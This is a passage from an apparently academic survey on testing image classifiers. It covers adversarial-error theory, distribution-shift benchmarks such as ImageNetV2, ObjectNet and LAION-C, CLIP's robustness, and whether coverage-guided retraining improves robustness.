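Real classes are far from evenly spread. If the images in a class used only half the range of each colour value, U would be at least 2^3,072, or about 10^925, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, which is equivalent to changing every value by about a third of its full range. In this simple form, the theorem also guarantees nothing at the usual limit of 8/255 per value, even for an evenly spread class.

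Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways around their result. The most important is that images may be highly concentrated, as in the example above. A classifier could also answer "don't know" instead of labelling every image, although an attacker could then alter ordinary photographs to get that answer. Compressing images to fewer dimensions might help if it doesn't remove information the classifier needs. Finally, errors might exist but be too hard for an attacker to compute.

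Shafahi and colleagues also argue that having more pixels does not in itself make images easier to attack. They proved that enlarging handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no new content, leaves the best possible robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, yet the CIFAR-10 networks they tested were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the images, the attacker and how one measures the change.

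### What errors in random noise reveal

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected adversarial errors to something that is much easier to measure. If the boundary between the correct label and the wrong ones is flat, and the network mislabels a share μ of noisy copies of an image, the nearest error is at a distance of

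d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. A network that misclassifies 1% of these noisy copies should therefore have an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

Real boundaries aren't flat, but attacks found errors at roughly the predicted distance for most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks tested. The formula is less reliable for a single image. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, while an attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

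Ford and colleagues prove, without assuming a flat boundary, that the median distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error is at most d for any network. The proof doesn't apply to the clean photograph, for which the evidence is only experimental.

Testing on noisy images is still an easy way to check a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that only made gradients useless to attackers, and none of them improved accuracy on noisy images. A tester who sees high robust accuracy but no improvement under noise should suspect that the attack missed errors. The check isn't perfect, because Ford and colleagues also found a network for handwritten digits that was more robust to small changes but no more accurate on noisy images.

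### The images that a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues offer a more recent explanation, which concerns the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold and define it as

{x : p(c | x) > 0.9},

meaning every image x to which the network gives class c a probability above 90%. Their samples of it are the images they made from random noise.

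They measure its dimension mainly with the participation ratio. If λ_j is the variance of the samples in direction j, the ratio is

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j².

The participation ratio is 10 for ten directions with equal variance, but only 1.2 for two directions with variances of 9 and 1. The 3,060 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy come from this ratio, which is about 10 for photographs of one class. A second method, which uses distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. For an ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

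Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set must come close to every image, including photographs of other classes. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term is the distance in directions that the ellipsoid doesn't extend into. Two independent random colour values differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and there are D − d such directions. The second term is how far the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is about 509. With d = 3,060, it is only 2.

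In their simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times as far as an attacker limited to 8/255 per value can move an image. The model explains why a larger dimension should bring the set closer, but not why errors are as close as they are.

They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional sets, and the results agreed. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had dimensions of about 1,400 to 3,000, depending on the class, while the most robust networks averaged around 250. They also predicted that random images would be further from lower-dimensional sets. This held too, with the squared distance falling from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional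 sets towards zero for the highest. ImageNet networks followed the same pattern.

The samples looked like static for most networks, but for a few classes in the most robust networks they were recognisable as dogs, horses and deer. Those classes had some of the lowest dimensions, such as 80 to 140 in one network.

CLIP, which links images with written descriptions, gave similar results although its training is very different. Salvatore and colleagues looked for images whose similarity to a description was at least 0.6, while real photographs typically score about 0.3. At full resolution, the set of images that matched "a photo of a bedroom" had a dimension above 135,000, and so did the set that matched a string of random letters. The result therefore applies to artificial images with unusually high scores, not to the images CLIP usually processes.

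### Does high dimension cause adversarial errors?

The correlation across the 18 networks could arise without dimension being the cause. Every sample began as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, the search changes the noise only slightly, so the samples remain almost as varied as the noise. Fooling a robust network takes larger changes, which can make the samples more alike. Low robustness could therefore produce both the high dimension and the short distance, in which case the two predictions would be partly the same test.

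The comparison with photographs is also uneven because the network's set includes every image it accepts, while the other set contains only photographs that someone took. People would also recognise cats in drawings, in false colours and under heavy noise, and nobody measured the dimension of the set that includes those images. That set would surely exclude static, so a large difference probably remains, but the figure of 10 to 20 is too low for a fair comparison.

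Researchers could test causation better by training networks to have lower-dimensional sets, without showing them any adversarial examples, and then attacking them. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension. Starting the search from varied photographs instead of noise would also show how much the measured dimension depends on the starting point. Salvatore and colleagues did start from photographs when they measured distances. The distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from noise, but the two were closely related.

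### Rival explanations and what they mean for coverage

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near each image, so small changes add up as in the weighted sum above. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues extended this idea to most common network designs in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019). Before training, a neuron with d inputs usually has weights of about 1/√d, so changing all d inputs in the worst direction has an effect proportional to d × 1/√d, or √d. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, which would make an untrained network about seven times as vulnerable. In their experiments, the pattern persisted after training but weakened when training penalised large gradients.

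On this account, adversarial errors come from the network, whereas in the concentration theorems they come from the distribution of the images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that photographs don't meet the theorems' assumptions and that higher resolution should make classification easier. Salvatore and colleagues object that attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one, which wouldn't happen if networks were linear near an image. These views can both be partly right, since a boundary can be flat enough that one step causes most of the errors but still curved enough that further steps cause more.

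If the linear explanation is right, most images have errors nearby, whatever they show. Attacking a modest random sample would then reveal the weakness about as well as attacking an image from every cell. The sample should come from outside the training set, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found very different gradients on training and test images.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. For example, a faint texture might be common in photographs of cats, and an attacker could add it to a photograph of a dog without visibly changing the picture. If this is right, coverage of visible features leaves out features that the network relies on. Testing for them would require images such as a dog with a cat's texture, which ordinary photography almost never supplies. Training on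 more photographs of the same kind wouldn't reduce the network's reliance on the texture either, because the texture would still predict the label.

Salvatore and colleagues reply that robust networks accept a much smaller range of images overall, besides ignoring certain patterns. This doesn't settle the question, because if a network ignores faint patterns, static might also need much larger changes before the network accepts it as a cat. If their explanation is right, most of the images that need correcting look like noise, so a set of natural images would not include them, however large it was.

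The concentration argument is more favourable to coverage, because if finding and repairing ordinary errors lowers the error rate, it should also push the remaining errors further away. But on the spheres, doubling their distance meant making errors thousands of times rarer, which few test programmes could achieve.

Testers can decide which images to attack without settling this debate. In the wildlife example, they could run AutoAttack on 100 fog photographs and 100 from each common cell, then compare the robust accuracies. Scionis and colleagues count up to 7,566 passes through the network per image for AutoAttack, so 1,000 images would take at most about 7.6 million. If robust accuracy is much lower in fog, testers have a reason to attack more fog images. If it is similar everywhere, filling more cells is unlikely to reveal much more about adversarial errors.

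## Measuring errors under distribution shift and the effect of broader training data

Adversarial attacks search for errors on images very close to photographs that a tester already has. Distribution shift causes errors on photographs unlike any the tester has collected, and coverage measured against the training images does not reveal them.

Suppose a company trains and tests a wildlife classifier on daytime photographs, and a customer installs it on cameras that take 30% of their pictures at night. The classifier mislabels 2% of day photographs and 25% of night photographs, so its error rate in use is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 25% = 8.9%. The company's test suite could cover every cell of a latent space learned from daytime images and still give an estimated error rate of 2%. Its coverage score would not depend on the classifier's accuracy on night photographs.

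Adding the customer's photographs doesn't solve the problem if a filter discards unfamiliar images before the tester counts errors. Suppose the tester adds 1,000 photographs, 300 of them taken at night, and the filter rejects 80% of the night ones. The remaining 760 contain 14 daytime errors and 15 night errors on average, so the measured error rate is 3.8%, compared with 8.9% without the filter. If the filter rejects the darkest pictures first, and the classifier does worst on those, the estimate will be even lower.

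Theory gives only a loose limit on how much accuracy can change under distribution shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) summarises classical results in which accuracy on two distributions can differ by at most some measure of the distance between them. One such measure, total variation distance, is 0.3 in the wildlife example because 30% of the images in use are of a kind absent from training. The company could therefore conclude only that the error rate in use is at most 32%. To learn more, testers need images from outside the original distribution.

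### Collecting a fresh sample by the original recipe

The mildest kind of shifted test set is one built to match the original distribution. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet. They searched the photo site Flickr for images from a similar period, paid online workers to check them under the original instructions, and sampled 10,000. They also made a new CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images from the same source as the original, which two graduate students labelled.

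Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Chance could account for only about one percentage point in a sample of 10,000 images. Researchers might also have tuned their networks to the old test images over a decade of repeated use, but then the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, and they lost slightly less than older ones. The remaining explanation is that the new images differ from the old ones. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

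Some of that difference comes from how they matched the two sets. They tried to give the new images the same selection frequency as the old ones, meaning the share of workers who agree that an image shows its class. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that nobody can measure this frequency exactly. Suppose ten workers judge each image and eight of them accept one. If the pool contains more poor images than good ones, that image's true frequency is more likely to be 70% than 90%. The new set can therefore be harder than the old one even when their measured frequencies match, and this bias accounts for part of the fall in accuracy.

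### Corrupting images and controlling the scene

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It consists of the original test photographs damaged by noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as compression. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists 19 corruptions, each applied at increasing severity. Under the original scoring rule, testers divide a classifier's error rate on the damaged images by that of AlexNet, an early neural network. If a classifier mislabels 40% of foggy images and AlexNet mislabels 80%, the classifier's score for fog is 50%. Such test sets need no new labels because the correct ones are already known, but they test only changes that someone thought to program.

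ObjectNet changes the scene instead. People photographed household objects for it against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints, so that a classifier can't rely on chairs standing upright in dining rooms. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet and has 18,574 photographs in those categories. Its makers reported that accuracy fell by about 40 to 45 points.

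The reanalysis *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that many of these photographs show cluttered scenes with several objects, while the classifiers had to give one label for the whole picture. Answering "table" for a teapot on a table is a different kind of error from failing to recognise an upside-down teapot. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) notes that a substantial fall in accuracy remains after allowing for problems with the labels.

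A different approach is to collect photographs that a classifier gets wrong. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 images that a ResNet-50 network mislabelled. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images performed close to random guessing on this set. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A test set built from one network's errors is therefore extremely hard for that network and less accurate ones, but soon stops being hard as networks improve.

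### Recent results

Training sets of hundreds of millions of web images already include blurred and compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found examples of ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, so they designed six distortions that should be rare even there. One rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different photograph, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. They applied all six at five strengths to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, which gave 131,040 test images.

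The tests covered 58 networks and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows results for one large network trained on LAION images and then on ImageNet. The last column is its accuracy after extra training on images with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
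| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes on top | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic of other pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Average accuracy on the distorted images rose from 57% to 88% after the extra training, so the images still contain most of the information needed to label them. The 57% is a poor guide to how often classifiers fail in practice, because the experimenters set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard network could only guess.

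To compare networks with people, nineteen volunteers labelled distorted images in a laboratory, viewing each for 2.5 seconds. The best networks clearly beat the best person on stickers, shapes and luminance. The two were about level on the other three distortions, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had far outperformed networks on distorted images. Networks still make different mistakes from people. On a scale where 1 means errors on exactly the same images and 0 means no more agreement than chance, networks and people scored between 0 and 0.4.

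Small networks still lose accuracy under mild shifts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, report a digit classifier with 98.7% accuracy on ordinary test images and 92.1% on a set in which half the digits were corrupted. If its accuracy on the uncorrupted half was still 98.7%, it labelled only about 85% of the corrupted digits correctly. The same calculation gives about 87% for digits from a different collection.

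### Accuracy on the line

On ImageNet, Recht and colleagues could predict a network's new accuracy from its old one with a simple formula:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A network with 80% ordinary accuracy should therefore get about 68.6% on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and found similar linear relationships between ordinary and shifted accuracy for other natural shifts. The linear fits explained nearly all the variation in accuracy between standard networks on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

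A network can do better on shifted images just because it is better on all images. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as the accuracy beyond what the line predicts:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the line fitted to standard networks. If the network with 80% ordinary accuracy gets 72% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

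A positive value isn't enough to recommend a network. Suppose a new training method produced that network from one with 85% ordinary accuracy, for which the line predicts 74.2% on ImageNetV2. The method would have moved the network above the line but lowered its accuracy on both test sets. Adversarially trained networks showed a similar pattern when tested on slightly different frames of the same video. On one collection, they were on average 6.7 points above the line, but comparable networks without adversarial training were more accurate on the shifted frames.

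Robustness to artificial image changes was a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Across non-standard networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Testing a classifier on blurred versions of old photographs therefore doesn't reliably show how well it will classify photographs from new cameras.

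Miller and colleagues extended the search to more than 3,000 networks and simpler classifiers. They plotted Φ⁻¹(accuracy) instead of accuracy, using the same bell-curve function as randomized smoothing. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a straight line would otherwise have to stop. R² in the table is the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Original images | Shifted images | R² |
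|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New sample, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Satellite pictures, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, networks that first learned from ImageNet | Other camera traps | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | Other camera traps | 0.536 |

Training for longer, changing the network's size or using a random part of the training set affected classifiers' accuracy on the original and shifted test sets, but the two accuracies still followed the same linear trend.

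### Why a line appears and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simplified model. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points with spread σ, and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary. If the centre of each cloud is a distance m from the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below x.

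The shift multiplies the centres' positions by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary, so the push hardly changes the distance to it. The new accuracy is then about Φ(αm / γσ), which gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

With α/γ = 0.7, the shift lowers one classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 91.9% and another's from 84.1% to 75.8%. The slope depends only on the shift, so classifiers with very different designs fall on the same line.

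The argument fails if the direction of the shift isn't random. An attacker who knows the classifier chooses the direction that causes the most errors, which is why networks with equal ordinary accuracy can have very different robust accuracy. The argument also fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise varied across pixels in the same pattern as the photographs, the line explained 93%.

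The most worrying exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals that a classifier must check for tumours. The hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in the training set, accuracy on a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each network's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, and neither did starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Testing these networks only on the training hospitals would therefore not have revealed which ones would fail at a new hospital.

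### Does broader training data reduce these errors?

Taori and colleagues compared networks against a trend line that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on the original test set. Of the methods they examined, only training on larger and more diverse datasets raised networks above this line on several natural shifts. The gains were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 percentage points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. Another network, trained on 300 million images, about 300 times the usual number, was 0.2 points below it.

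CLIP, the model that links images with words, made a larger difference. Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP loses about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigates why. CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in the number and source of its training images, its use of captions in training and written descriptions when labelling, and its loss function, which rewards matching each image with its own caption.

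To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one set of networks on these images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both sets followed the same linear trend between standard accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

They then did the reverse, keeping a broader set of images (15 million Flickr photographs) and removing most of the language. A network first learned from the pictures alone, then from simple labels for about 11% of them, which the experimenters assigned by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same photographs with full captions. Changing the written descriptions improved accuracy on the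 shifted sets no more than its effect on ordinary accuracy would predict, and loss functions similar to CLIP's gave little or no robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. Earlier work had already found that changing only the number of images moves networks along the line.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Keeping the images the same gave them strong evidence against captions as the cause. Their evidence for diversity is weaker, because the experiments varied the source of the images rather than their diversity. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also notes that the networks had low accuracy, so the results may not carry over fully to more accurate ones.

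### General breadth or coverage of the tested domain

CLIP might do well on sketches because broad data teaches it what objects look like, or because its training data contain many sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found reasons to suspect the second explanation. About 3.1% of the sketches in one test set had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP network trained on LAION correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in LAION, but only 35% of those with nothing similar.

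They tested the idea by removing images from CLIP's training data and retraining. The starting collection held 201 million images, including all of ImageNet's. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, using another CLIP network to measure similarity. They then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than this one was, so that the test set was as far from CLIP's training data as from ImageNet's. Renditions in the table are artworks, toys and other depictions of ImageNet classes.

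| LAION images removed | Number removed | Sketches | Renditions | ObjectNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% | 59.7% |
| Too similar to the sketches | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% | 59.5% |
| Too similar to the renditions | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% | 59.6% |
| Too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% | 58.6% |

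Close matches between training and test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the trend among networks trained on ImageNet to estimate that a network as accurate as CLIP on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on sketches. CLIP scored 50.2% with the close matches in its training data and 44.8% without them, so removing them eliminated about 5 of its 36 extra percentage points.

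However, the procedure left millions of other sketches in place. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, it removed sketches that closely resembled that image but kept sketches of cats, cars and houses. The remaining 31 points could still come from the model's exposure to sketches in general.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, addresses this by separating whole domains. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural or as renditions, depending mainly on whether the picture keeps fine texture, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Almost every test set that was supposed to contain a single domain included some images from another. CLIP lost a significant part of its performance when they trained it without images from the tested domain.

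When the shift is a change of style, much of the gain therefore comes from training on images from the tested domain, though not from near-copies of the test images. Results on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 give more support to the idea that broad training data helps in general. CLIP is above the line on both, even though LAION contains no closer matches to them than ImageNet does, and removing its few close matches barely changed the results.

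Broader training data also seems to help only when it includes the kind of variation that the shift brings. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, training on ImageNet first changed the line for camera traps but not for satellite pictures. They suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with new camera positions but not with images all taken from directly overhead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that they could discard about half of their 200 million LAION images, starting with those least like a test set, without reducing accuracy on it. A classifier meant for night photographs would probably gain more from training on a modest number of them than from millions of extra pictures of other things.

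### Choosing which shifted images to label

A company with 10,000 unlabelled photographs from a new site may be able to label only 100 of them. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 ways of choosing which inputs to label, including several of the coverage and diversity measures described earlier. They tested 13 networks in 30 settings, using handwritten digits, road images, film reviews and Android apps. In the shifted settings, half the inputs came from the original distribution, and the other half were corrupted, adversarially changed, or drawn from a different date, source or mix of classes. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs, which made 1,640 combinations.

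The seven digit settings are the only ones with image classifiers. Averaged over them and over the four sizes, a suite of 125 images contained:

| How the method chooses images | Errors | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|
| Highest distance-based surprise | 85.5 | 11.8 |
| Least certain predictions (DeepGini) | 70.4 | 12.0 |
| At random | 14.1 | 3.0 |
| Highest geometric diversity | 14.1 | 2.9 |
| Highest neuron coverage | 6.0 | 1.2 |
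| Highest k-multisection coverage | 5.8 | 1.3 |

This tests coverage more directly than correlations across random suites do, because the suites were built to score as high as possible. Suites built with the two neuron measures found fewer than half as many errors as randomly chosen ones. Geometric diversity also did no better than random choice, although Aghababaeyan and colleagues had found that it correlated with faults in every setting they tried. The digit networks are small and old, so the result needs repeating on photographs. For networks that predict steering angles, neuron coverage found the most errors, 66 per suite compared with 38 for random choice.

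Surprise scores worked well because the method picked the most surprising images instead of one from every bucket. But finding many errors doesn't always mean finding many faults. On the set with adversarial digits, all 125 images chosen for surprise were errors, but they fell into only about 7 clusters. The images chosen for uncertainty included 118 errors, which fell into 16 or 17 clusters. The ranking of the methods changed little between kinds of shift.

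Choosing test inputs at random gave the best estimates of accuracy, off by 2.0 points on average over the 22 classification settings, which include reviews and apps. Estimates from suites chosen for geometric diversity were off by 2.2 points. Those from suites chosen for surprise were off by 73, because these suites consisted mostly of misclassified inputs and the experimenters counted the errors without any correction. Four methods designed to estimate accuracy did no better than random choice.

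Retraining on test suites chosen for k-multisection coverage raised classification accuracy the most, by an average of 4.4 points, while suites chosen for geometric diversity raised it by 4.3. Retraining on suites chosen for surprise lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on average, mostly because of large losses on Android apps, but it improved the digit classifiers in all seven settings. Gains were generally small unless the new images included adversarial examples.

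## Retraining to see whether added coverage removes errors

When testing finds images that a network misclassifies, engineers usually try to fix the errors by labeling those images correctly, adding them to the training set and retraining the network. If coverage is a good guide to which images to add, a network retrained on images from newly covered cells should make fewer errors than one retrained on other images.

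### Telling a repair from memorising

Suppose a tester alters 200 wildlife photographs in five ways each, and the classifier mislabels all 1,000 results. After retraining on them, it labels 990 correctly. This is weak evidence that retraining fixed the underlying problem, because a large network can memorise 1,000 images. Holding back a random fifth of the images from retraining hardly helps, since more than 99% of those held back would have another version of the same photograph in the training set. The tester should instead hold back 40 photographs with all their altered versions.

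Accuracy on the held-back images starts at zero, and any retraining changes some borderline labels, so accuracy will probably rise even if the network learned nothing from the new images. The tester therefore needs control networks trained for the same length of time, as in the retraining check on Aghababaeyan and colleagues' fault clusters. Suppose the repaired network labels 60% of the held-back images correctly, a control trained with no new images gets 25% right, and a control trained on altered images that did not raise coverage gets 58% right. Most of the gain then comes from adding altered images, and choosing them by coverage adds only two percentage points.

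The tester should also measure the repaired network's accuracy on ordinary photographs and run the search again, because the network may have new errors on other inputs.

### Retraining on images that raise coverage

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) used a control of this kind in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, which repeated and extended a 2020 experiment by Yan and colleagues. Both groups altered the training images one batch at a time with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided generator with nine kinds of alteration. They kept the altered images that the network mislabelled and that raised neuron coverage, then retrained the network on a series of growing training sets with increasing coverage.

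None of the quality measures improved steadily as coverage rose. These measures mostly describe behaviour under attack, such as the share of adversarial examples the network mislabels. A measure can improve overall without improving at every step, so this result alone is weak evidence against coverage.

For a more informative comparison, Yang and colleagues also retrained networks on images that the network mislabelled but that did not raise coverage. These networks did not differ significantly from those retrained on coverage-raising images on any of 11 measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The comparison could still have missed a modest benefit, and the two kinds of training set could differ in size because the procedure kept every image that qualified.

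They then compared DeepHunter with two gradient-based attacks, PGD and the one-step fast gradient sign method. The networks mislabelled significantly more of the attacks' images than of DeepHunter's, which is unsurprising because the attacks search directly for errors and DeepHunter alters images at random.

Gradient attacks are also the basis of adversarial training, the standard defence. At each training step, a program attacks the current network and trains it on the altered images. With x_i as a training image, y_i its label and δ_i a change within the limit, the aim is to find weights that give

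min over weights of Σ max over δ_i of loss(x_i + δ_i, y_i).

Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images also did not repair the errors that gradient attacks had found. Yan and colleagues had suggested that this was because DeepHunter makes alterations such as rotation and blur, which gradient attacks cannot make. Yang and colleagues tested this with a version of DeepHunter that changed only contrast, brightness and individual pixel values, but adversarial training was no better against that version.

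The size of the changes may partly explain this. The attacks on CIFAR-10 could change each colour value by at most 16/255, while darkening a photograph by a fifth lowers its brightest values by 51/255. Coverage-guided testing therefore found fewer errors, but some were of a different kind. A program that darkened and rotated images without measuring coverage might have found those too.

Both kinds of retraining had a cost. Accuracy on ordinary images fell significantly after retraining (p = 0.002).

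### Whether gains in coverage predict gains in robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared far more networks. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the images from each attack, which gave 100 networks in all. They estimated robustness with the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score, an estimate of how much an image must change before the network can label it differently.

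They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of network pairs in which the network with higher coverage is also more robust, minus the share in which it is less robust. Correlations between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs.

That comparison provides little evidence about thorough testing, because Dong and colleagues ran the same test suite on every network, so differences in coverage came from the networks' designs and weights. Their other analysis, which is more relevant to testers, measured how much the adversarial images raised coverage and how much retraining on those images raised robustness. They found no significant positive correlation for any coverage measure, and top-k neuron coverage had a negative correlation with the CLEVER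 score on CIFAR-10.

With 42 retrained digit networks and 33 retrained CIFAR-10 networks in the analysis, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.21 for the digit networks or 0.24 for the CIFAR-10 networks to count as significant, so weaker correlations could exist. The experiment shows that a rise in coverage is a poor predictor of a rise in robustness, but it does not test images selected for coverage, because its images came from attacks.

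Dong and colleagues suggest that retraining a network differs from fixing a bug in ordinary software. A bug fix changes a few lines of a program, but retraining can change every weight and in effect produce a new network. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose most in the networks that best preserved the original network's correct labels.

### Making coverage a goal of training

Engineers can also reward coverage during training instead of adding images. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, did this with a measure that has no cells. If a_i is the distribution of neuron i's activations and U_i is an even spread over its range, the neuron's coverage is

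Cov_i = −KL(U_i ‖ a_i),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Coverage is highest, at zero, when the neuron uses its whole range equally often. Training then minimises the usual loss minus 100 times the average coverage.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is adversarial training with an attack that tries to raise both loss and coverage.

| Training | No attack | One-step attack | PGD | Images altered to raise coverage |
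|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 20% | 13% | 81% |
| Ordinary, rewarding coverage | 81% | 40% | 28% | 58% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 79% | 69% | 71% | 82% |
| Adversarial (PGD plus coverage) | 77% | 34% | 34% | 84% |

Rewarding coverage doubled accuracy under PGD, but adversarial training did far better. Adding coverage to the attack removed most of the benefit of adversarial training, probably because it weakened the attack, as it had in Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments. The network that learned to use its neurons evenly was also only 58% accurate, instead of 81%, on images altered to raise coverage.

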